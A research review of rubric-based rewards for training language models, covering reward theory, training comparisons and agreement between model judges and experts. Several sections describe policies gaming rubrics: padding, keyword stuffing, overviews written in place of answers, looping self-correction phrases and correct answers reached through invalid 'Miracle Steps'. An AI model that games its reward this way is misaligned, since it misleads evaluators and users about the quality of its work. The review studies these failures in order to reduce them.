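Training on an incomplete rubric isn't necessarily harmful, but it does harm if pursuing the listed criteria takes away from things the rubric leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things people value. They identify the conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely drives total value arbitrarily low. They also show that updating the reward over time can lead to better outcomes, an idea behind several later attempts to fix rubric rewards.

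*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a result from economics about employees who neglect whatever their bonus doesn't measure. In the paper's model, a policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. The reward covers only some of these qualities and drives part of the policy's behaviour. Under these assumptions, the policy puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, or at best the right amount.

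For example, suppose completeness and accuracy matter equally, the rubric measures only completeness, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it. If the policy gives equal weight to the reward and true value, it puts 80% of its effort into completeness and 20% into accuracy, instead of dividing it equally.

Wang and Huang describe this distortion as inevitable, but they measure it against an ideal division of effort, and untrained models are far from that ideal. Training can also make a policy more capable, which is like increasing its budget. A policy could therefore give accuracy less than its ideal share of effort and still become more accurate than it was before training. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

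### Why errors at the top of the scale matter most

All real rewards contain errors, so it helps to know which ones do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the standard training objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original policy $\pi_0$. A known result gives the policy that maximises it:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

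The proxy reward $r$ appears in an exponent, so training multiplies the probability of high-scoring answers far more than that of average ones. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens this effect.

To isolate the effect of errors, Zhang and colleagues express an answer's true quality as its rank among the original policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that the proxy may put answers in the wrong order but spreads its scores in the same way. The amount of drift then depends only on $\beta$, and the average true quality after training is

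$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true rank of the answer that the proxy places at rank $u$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tenth of answers that the proxy scores highest receives 63% of the total weight in this average, and the lower half receives less than 1%. A perfect proxy would bring the average to the 90th percentile. Shuffling the lower half would make almost no difference. But if the proxy swapped the best tenth of answers with the worst tenth, the average would fall to the 33rd percentile.

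Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. But under their formula, if the proxy reverses the order within the best tenth and ranks everything else correctly, the average falls only from the 90th percentile to the 89th, and the loss can't exceed ten percentile points at any $\beta$. The severe losses come from poor answers that receive top scores. Percentiles may understate how much better an excellent answer is, but the formula gives at least as much reason to worry about a policy finding bad answers that the rubric scores highly.

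The assumption about the spread of scores also fits rubrics poorly. Ten equally weighted yes/no criteria produce only 11 possible scores, and different patterns of marks can earn the same reward, as Yazdani and colleagues point out. For example, a response can meet exactly five of the ten criteria in 252 ways.

### Writing criteria that separate good answers

Excellent answers are rare in the output of the model being trained, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. They scored a pool of these answers with the current rubric, gave the top two to GPT-4.1, and asked it to turn the differences between them into new or sharper criteria, then repeated this with further pairs. For one medical prompt, two answers tied, and comparing them produced a new criterion that only one met: requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. RubricHub's third stage uses much the same idea.

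They tested the method by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from a wider set of strong models. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Training method | General prompts | Health | Finance |
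|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitating the "great" answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs of great and diverse answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

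Better comparison answers produced better rubrics in every domain. Reinforcement learning with the unrefined rubrics did worse than simple imitation on general and health prompts. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't distort the results. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, not people's. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, also rose, from 0.30 with the initial rubrics to 0.35 with the most refined ones.

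The theory treats choosing between two strong answers as the most important task, and the refined rubrics were still poor at it. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of these pairs and the best refined version on 49.2%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs of weaker answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 66.2% of the time.

Another weakness may be where the comparison answers come from. Answers from strong models are unlikely to contain the odd tricks that a policy learns when trained to maximize a score, so comparing them gives the rubric writer little reason to forbid those tricks. Pairs of weaker answers led to new penalties and prohibitions somewhat more often than pairs of great ones.

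### Why a weighted sum rewards longer answers

A mediocre answer can reach a high score by becoming longer. Under a weighted sum, adding a sentence pays off whenever the points it is likely to gain exceed the points it is likely to lose. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined are mostly presence-based, so an extra sentence could gain many points but lose few.

Suppose a rubric has 20 points, and the core of an answer earns 12. Each extra sentence has a 10% chance of gaining a point by mentioning something else on the list and a 2% chance of losing a point by introducing a fault that the rubric penalises, so it adds 0.08 points on average. The table shows four answers with the same core and different amounts of extra material.

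| Extra sentences | Expected points | Expected reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.60 | −1.34 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 0.62 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 0.64 | +0.45 |
| 15 | 13.2 | 0.66 | +1.34 |

The differences in reward are small, but after GRPO rescales them, they strongly discourage the shortest answer and reinforce the longest. Real scores would be noisier, and each added sentence would gain less as fewer criteria remained unmet. A penalty of more than 0.08 points per sentence would reverse the incentive. Without such a penalty, training rewards *padding*, which is material the policy adds because it satisfies criteria, whether or not the reader needs it.

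*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extends this argument from length to difficulty. Under a weighted sum, making a criterion 10% more likely to be met adds the same expected reward whether the criterion is easy or hard. If a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water have equal weight, they earn the same reward, but the reminder is much easier to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also objects that lesser criteria can make up for a failed essential one, as in the bicarbonate rubric.

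Raising the weight of the hard criterion helps less if the judge marks it unreliably. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* treats a criterion's real influence as its weight multiplied by its *reward gain*, the difference between the average mark for answers that meet it and for those that don't. With yes/no marks, a perfect judge has a gain of 1 and a judge who guesses has a gain of 0. Mistral-7B, a small model, had an average gain of 0.71, with wide variation between criteria. Correcting for this variation made results worse in most tests, even with the true labels available, partly because scaling up a weak signal also scales up its noise.

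The incentive to pad can be measured before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how a weighted-sum reward changed when an untrained 4-billion-parameter model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Naming a specific item without analysing it, a form of *keyword stuffing*, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

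The size of the incentive to add material depends on the criteria. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward in all four domains, by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Just naming an item raised it about a third as much in medicine but had no detectable effect in science, where the criteria require things like a derivation. Rewarding extra material doesn't always make answers worse. Policies trained on the writing rubrics improved on criteria held out from training, though the paper doesn't establish why.

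Length may also be more a symptom than a cause. Halving the maximum response length in medical training made answers 42% shorter, but their score on physicians' criteria not used in training barely changed. It was 27.1, compared with 26.0 for the longer answers and 54.1 for the untrained model. The shorter answers seem to have had the same faults.

Rubric training does not always produce longer answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training with human-written rubrics and 364 after training with the paper's own reusable criteria. The original model's answers may have been wordy enough to lose a lot of material without failing many criteria.

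## Training comparisons: rubrics against single scores, reward models and pass/fail checks

The most direct test of a reward is to train several copies of one model on the same prompts, give each copy a different reward, and compare the results. But other things often change along with the reward. A rubric may contain facts that the rival reward lacks, or a stronger model may have written it. The final test may also resemble one reward more than the other. Most published comparisons favour rubrics, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on these differences.

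### Rubrics against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and others on about 20,000 scientific ones. Their best rubric reward was the implicit kind, in which GPT-4o-mini reads the rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10. They mainly compared it with a direct Likert score, the same kind of rating but based only on the prompt and the answer. In their ICLR 2026 results, models trained with the rubric reward scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, than models trained with the Likert score. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain on a score of 25 would be about 8 points.

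The HealthBench figure needs more caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, although the test used physicians' criteria. If a policy had learned to write answers that this judge credits too generously, its test score could have risen without its answers improving. GPT-4o-mini later proved easy to exploit as a judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies can earn credit from a training judge that stronger judges would not give.

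The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because that benchmark does not share this weakness. Each question has one correct option, and a program read the policy's choice from its answer. The researchers used GPT-4o only when the program found no choice, and only to check whether the answer matched the correct option. They also shuffled the options and averaged the scores from ten runs.

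The team also tested a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing no factual errors, which did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Splitting a judgement into narrower questions was therefore not enough to produce these gains, which seem to depend on telling the judge what a good answer to the particular prompt contains.

A reference answer can give the judge much the same information. A smaller experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The table shows the HealthBench scores with and without a reference answer, which was given to the judge in the Likert setup and to the rubric writer in the rubric setup.

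| Reward | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likert score | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the Likert score helped almost as much as adding a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward "significantly surpasses" the Likert score with a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. The rubric's advantage was 4.2 points when both rewards had a reference and 8.1 points when neither did.

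Differences of about a point may be noise. What appears to be the same rubric set-up scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another of the paper's tables. Physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below the synthetic ones, but this is weak evidence of a real difference.

Which model wrote the rubrics had a fairly small effect on scores. Without reference answers, and with a slightly different set of training prompts, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 31.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The GPT-4o-mini score was almost 9 points higher than the score from training on that model's direct ratings of answers. GPT-4o-mini had no extra information when it wrote the rubrics, so better information can't explain the gain.

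There are two likely explanations. Writing down the requirements first may make the judge more accurate. It may also teach the policy to cover the kind of points that earn credit on HealthBench, which also grades with rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond result suggests that the second explanation doesn't account for all of the improvement, but that result comes from a different training set, and the gain was much smaller.

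Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubrics to see which ones mattered:

| Rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Without category labels | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. The researchers suggest that the synthetic pitfalls were too vague to help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The test may also have missed an effect, since HealthBench's criteria mostly check whether a response includes something, so a policy could make more mistakes and lose few points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that penalties are useless.

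The rubric's advantage also varied between judges. In medical training runs, it was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one, and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage was largest with the weakest judge, which fits the idea that a rubric supplies knowledge the judge lacks, but the pattern is too irregular to predict easily how much a rubric would help a much stronger judge.

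### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares rubrics with trained reward models. The Apple team ranked its pairs of answers by several methods and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of rankings. For the checklist ranking, a 72-billion-parameter judge scored every item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, the team gave the program's result and the judge's score equal weight.

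The table compares the resulting models with the starting model. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer meets explicit requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test ordinary requests. The Arena-Hard scores here are adjusted for style and the AlpacaEval scores for length.

| Source of the rankings | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
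| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models" reports that only training with a checklist improved the model on all five tests. The most controlled comparison is with the same judge giving a single score, and the checklist did better every time. The paper's title is too broad, though, because training with Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, gave better results than the checklist on both tests of ordinary requests. The checklist beat the reward models on tests that, like the checklist itself, break an instruction into separate requirements.

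In one of the team's examples, a judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and an answer that mixed fragments of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The Skywork model got this pair right, but it gave very different scores (33.1 and 8.0) to two equally acceptable sentences containing the word "dense". The checklist scores for those sentences were 97.3 and 96.6.

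The reward models were still more accurate at predicting which answer people had labelled as better. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, which tests this ability, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. This fits the theoretical result that a more accurate reward isn't always better for training. Developers therefore can't choose a training reward only by how often it agrees with labels.

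Results also depended on how the team wrote the checklists. Its preferred method first generated answers of varying quality and then listed the ways they could fail. Training with checklists written from the instruction alone gave 76.9 on IFEval, slightly worse than no training, and 72.8 on FollowBench. When training began from a version of the model without instruction tuning, imitating existing answers gave a higher FollowBench score than using checklists, 55.8 to 51.7.

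All the main checklist results also include the requirement, weighted at the maximum of 100, that the team added after early policies wrote overviews instead of answers. The published scores therefore measure only how checklists perform after someone has noticed and blocked one way of gaming them.

Another disadvantage was that grading the answers took about 92 hours on eight GPUs, while training each model took about three. Averaging 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

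### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Researchers can compare rubrics and pass/fail checks directly in mathematics, where developers can use either. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what a policy learns when it is rewarded only for the final answer.

One study found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers often reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. In a "Miracle Step", the study's term, the solution breaks down and the correct result then appears without a derivation. For example, a model sets up the wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

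The model may have memorized some of these answers. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of invalid reasoning. They point out that this is only a correlation. Whatever the cause, a pass/fail check reinforces a Miracle Step as strongly as it does a sound derivation.

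Their alternative reward used a rubric for each problem, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to address these failures. For example, the rubrics required each step of a solution to follow from earlier ones and accepted any valid method. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate Gemini's grading, used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps, one with this reward and one with a pass/fail check.

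Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A problem counted as solved if Gemini accepted both the reasoning and the answer in at least one attempt. The rubric-trained model solved 62.6% of the problems and the other model 26.7%.

Checking the reasoning is essential with so many attempts, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But this check makes the result depend on Gemini, which also wrote the rubrics and supplied the grades for training the scorer. Human annotators reviewed a sample and found that Gemini had rejected 93 of 555 sound solutions and accepted 9 of 304 flawed ones. Eight of the nine wrongly accepted solutions came from the model trained on final answers, so these errors don't seem to explain the rubric's lead.

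The mix of errors changed too. The table counts solutions that reached the right answer despite a flaw.

| Flaw | Pass/fail training | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 232 | 113 |
| Relying on an unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to longer derivations, which make small slips more likely. The counts exclude any solution to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, because a rubric reward could not have corrected it. This is reasonable for studying what the reward can fix, but it leaves out the flaws that the rubrics missed. In a separate test of the scorer, 17.6% of solutions with the top score were still flawed, and training amplifies errors at the top of the scale most.

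Rubric training also made solutions longer. The researchers argue that this wasn't padding, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct. But padding depends on whether length raises the reward, which a correlation with correctness doesn't show. Longer solutions may also reflect harder problems.

It is also unclear how much the rubrics themselves contributed, because the policy trained on them benefited from Gemini's judgement on every problem, while the pass/fail policy received only a yes or no. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that testing Gemini as a direct scorer would cost too much, at roughly 200 requests per problem. But that figure assumes a separate request for each step. The rubric reward provides only one score per solution, and getting that from Gemini directly would take about ten requests per problem by the same estimate.

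Larger models also reach right answers by invalid reasoning. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had solved them only through flawed reasoning, human graders found flaws in 4 of the 29 correct solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of the 25 from o4-mini. Both models date from 2025, and some of o4-mini's solutions were too terse to assess properly. Pass/fail checks can go wrong in other subjects too. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes medical training in which policies gave the answer straight away or ignored the required structure, and a check that scores only the chosen option gives full marks for both.

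### Do rubrics lead to more right answers?

A model's reasoning could improve without its accuracy changing. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on two larger models and scored the models by their final answers. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by contrasting correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

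| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Pass/fail check, GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Pass/fail check, DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric score for each step, plus a check on the answer | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Replacing GRPO with DAPO while keeping a pass/fail reward added 9 to 11 points. Xie and colleagues used DAPO's training settings for their own method, so DAPO is the right baseline. Training with a single rubric score beat DAPO with a pass/fail reward by only 1.7 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger one, and did worse on some tests. If a study compared rubrics only with plain GRPO, readers could easily credit the rubrics for gains that came from better training settings.

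The larger gain came from scoring each step separately. Xie and colleagues examined about 1,000 solutions from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and found that half of those with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. Of the steps in correct solutions, 18.2% were wrong, and of the steps in incorrect solutions, 49.9% were right. A single score, whether from a rubric or a pass/fail check, gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it reinforces the wrong steps in correct solutions and discourages the right steps in incorrect ones.

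Their method has a judge assign each criterion to a step, and then uses this advantage for each token:

$$\hat{A}_i^{(t)} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \tilde{r}_i^{(t)}$$

The fraction is the ordinary GRPO advantage, where $r_i$ depends mostly on whether solution $i$ has the right final answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The extra term $\tilde{r}_i^{(t)}$ is the number of standard deviations by which the rubric score of the step containing token $t$ is above or below the average for the same-numbered step in other solutions.

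Xie and colleagues claim that keeping the two parts separate stops a policy from raising its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, but the formula does not guarantee this. If half the solutions in a group are right, a wrong one has an answer advantage of −1. A step in that wrong solution that scores 1.5 standard deviations above its counterparts still has an overall advantage of +0.5. Training therefore reinforces the step, which helps if it is good but does harm if the judge has been fooled into overrating it. Merging the two parts into one score reduced accuracy by only half a point, which suggests that the separation is not the most important part of the method.

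The study also reports a possible case of reward hacking. On AIME 2025, the model trained with a single rubric score averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases per solution, up from 0.9 before training. It fell into loops, such as starting again from the first step, in 48.1% of solutions, and those solutions were right less than half as often as the others. Xie and colleagues think the model learned to display effort because the rubrics reward visible checking. Scoring each step separately reduced looping to 26.5% of solutions.

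But rubrics may not be the only cause. The untrained model already looped in 56.8% of its solutions, although it rarely used the phrases. During the development of DeepSeek-R1, a model also learned to re-examine its own work when only the final answer earned a reward. Rubric training clearly changed the form of the loops, but the study gives no comparable figures for pass/fail training, so we can't tell how much of the self-correction would have appeared without rubrics.

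Other evidence on accuracy is weaker. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics from scientific documents, and it improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to those documents. Their abstract compares the result only with the original model, so the gain shows that rubric training can transfer to other tasks, but not that it works better than a pass/fail check.

### Combining a rubric with a check on the answer

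A check on the final answer is safer than a rubric when a policy can easily imitate what the rubric rewards. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongTraceRL* with questions about long collections of documents. Each question requires the model to connect facts about a chain of people, places or events. Their "rubric" is the share of names from this chain that appear in the response, so a policy can score well by copying names without working out how they are connected.

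To prevent this, the researchers gave credit for names only when the final answer was right:

$$r = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{names}} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer, $r_{\text{names}}$ is the score for names relative to the best response in the group, and $\alpha$ was 0.3 in the main runs. The table shows the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on five tests of long-document reasoning.

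| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3 |
| Final answer only | 53.7 |
| Final answer, plus names in every response | 57.1 |
| Final answer, plus names in correct responses only | 59.0 |

Both mixed rewards beat a reward for the final answer alone, even though the names are a crude measure of reasoning. Restricting the credit for names to correct responses added almost 2 points. When every response could earn that credit, the combined reward ended higher, which isn't surprising since wrong answers could now earn something, but accuracy and the score for names were both lower. These lower test scores are better evidence than the higher reward that the extra credit misdirected the training.

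The benefit was smaller on the other models. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the restricted mixture added 0.9 points on an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.4 on a 30-billion-parameter one. Raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 57.1.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies a similar idea within the rubric. The Huawei researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on questions about images. If an answer clearly fails any essential criterion, its whole reward is zero. Where possible, a model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't shown the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reporting the value in the answer.

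Across 15 tests, this reward beat a pass/fail check on each of three training sets, by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. Most of these tests have definite answers, so they don't favour the rubric's format. But several leading models helped write the rubrics, so part of the gain may again come from the extra information those models supplied.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) makes a similar compromise, using a reward model instead of a rubric. It ties the reward model's finer scores to a program's pass/fail check for correctness, to keep the stability of the check while providing more signal than pass or fail alone.

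A mixed reward can also help when most answers are already correct. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. Experts at the investment company Vanguard graded about 100 rewrites and gave their reasons, which the team turned into four criteria. The final reward combined a judge's marks on these criteria with an automatic score for the documents the query retrieved.

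With a pass/fail reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups, so the rest gave the policy no training signal. With the mixed reward, scores differed within 44% of groups, and retrieval improved by up to 6%. Much of the new signal probably came from ranking successful rewrites, although Bansal and colleagues emphasise the help on hard prompts. Under the pass/fail reward, every rewrite succeeded in roughly three quarters of groups and every rewrite failed in only about 18%. The experts' criteria may not have been the main source of the new signal, since the automatic part of the reward was also graded rather than pass/fail.

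Withholding credit from wrong answers removes the partial credit that lets a policy learn from groups with no right answer.

It also needs a reliable test of what counts as wrong. In the bicarbonate example, the safe answer omits the formula and the unsafe one gets the dose wrong, so each misses an essential criterion. Under the Huawei team's rule, both would score zero, and training would no longer reward the safe answer more than the unsafe one.

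## Human experts: does a high rubric score mean a better answer?

Programs and model judges measured nearly all the gains in the training comparisons. To find out whether rubrics capture what people want, researchers also have to compare the scores with people's judgments. Even if a judge marks every criterion as an expert would, the total score might rank whole answers badly. A rubric that ranks existing answers well also might not train a model to write better ones. Researchers have tested the marking of criteria, the ranking of answers and the effect of training separately, with quite different results.

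### Does a judge mark criteria as experts do?

The largest test comes from HealthBench, where OpenAI compared 60,896 physician judgements of whether answers met particular criteria with those of its grading model, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the main results: physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians in the same range, and its macro F1 score, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.709. According to *Health-SCORE*, GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician's agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never fell into the bottom third of physicians.

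Matching physicians is a modest achievement because the physicians often disagreed with each other. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The test also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations. Most training rubrics contain criteria specific to one prompt, which may be easier or harder to mark.

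Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, though this is partly arithmetic, since the same marks defined both quality and disagreement. GRPO often compares answers of similar quality, so training probably depends heavily on the distinctions that experts find hardest.

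Small disagreements about criteria can add up to large differences in score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Across 78 cases, their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, out of a maximum of 1. By comparison, a strict judge scored the safe and unsafe answers to the bicarbonate question only 0.17 apart.

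The main model grader in *JHealthBench-L* did better, with an average error of 0.144. But the researchers compared it with labels that physicians had agreed on after settling their disagreements, and these are easier to match than one physician's opinion. On 52 English cases with the original physicians' marks, the graders scored 0.67 on a balanced version of F1, below the 0.73 that physicians scored against each other.

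*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on harder criteria from instruction-following tasks. It started with criteria on which four model judges had disagreed when reading a whole checklist at once. If the four agreed after marking a criterion separately, it went into an "easy" set. If they still disagreed, two more models reviewed the judges' reasons, and if those two agreed, the criterion went into a "hard" set. The benchmark has 3,486 judgements. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing.

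| Judge | Easy criteria | Hard criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the hard criteria. Gpt-oss-120b, which Li and colleagues used as the judge in their RubricHub training, got about a quarter of them wrong. These figures overstate the errors in ordinary use, because the researchers had discarded every criterion on which the four judges agreed at the start. Models also produced the labels, and two people who checked a sample of 160 agreed with only 85% of them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct.

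A judge's accuracy also depended on how it applied the rubric. When GPT-4.1 gave its reasons before marking, it was right 82.2% of the time with one criterion per request and 70.4% with the whole checklist at once. Pan and colleagues also had three judges mark the same set of answers with a whole checklist per request and no reasons. GPT-4o found that the answers met 80% of the requirements, and GPT-5.1 found 55%. When the judges marked each criterion separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

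### Do rubric totals rank answers as experts do?

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring against direct comparisons on legal work. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a private collection built by the legal AI company Harvey, and legal experts had written and reviewed the rubrics. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities such as precision, completeness and nuance. The answers therefore had an intended quality order that did not depend on either method of judging.

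For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
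| Single judgements favouring the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A perfect order has a rank correlation of 1, and random orders average 0. Pooling the lawyers' judgements exaggerates the difference between the methods. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method, and with that many people, even a modest tendency in each to pick the better answer produces a nearly perfect combined order. The rates for single judgements better show how much a lawyer could detect with each method, and they differ by about 13 percentage points.

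Length accounts for much of the lawyers' success with pairs. Claude wrote more when the prompt asked for better work, so the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons after the researchers replaced the lower-level answer with one longer than the excellent answer. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the original lower-level answer had 1,000, the replacement had about 3,000. The lawyers chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

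Yang and colleagues used a simple model to separate the effect of length, $L$, from everything else, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time, a little above the 54% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the longer answers. Some of the preference for longer answers may also be justified, since a longer legal analysis can cover more of what a client needs. But the result suggests that replacing rubrics with expert comparisons would not remove the incentive to pad answers.

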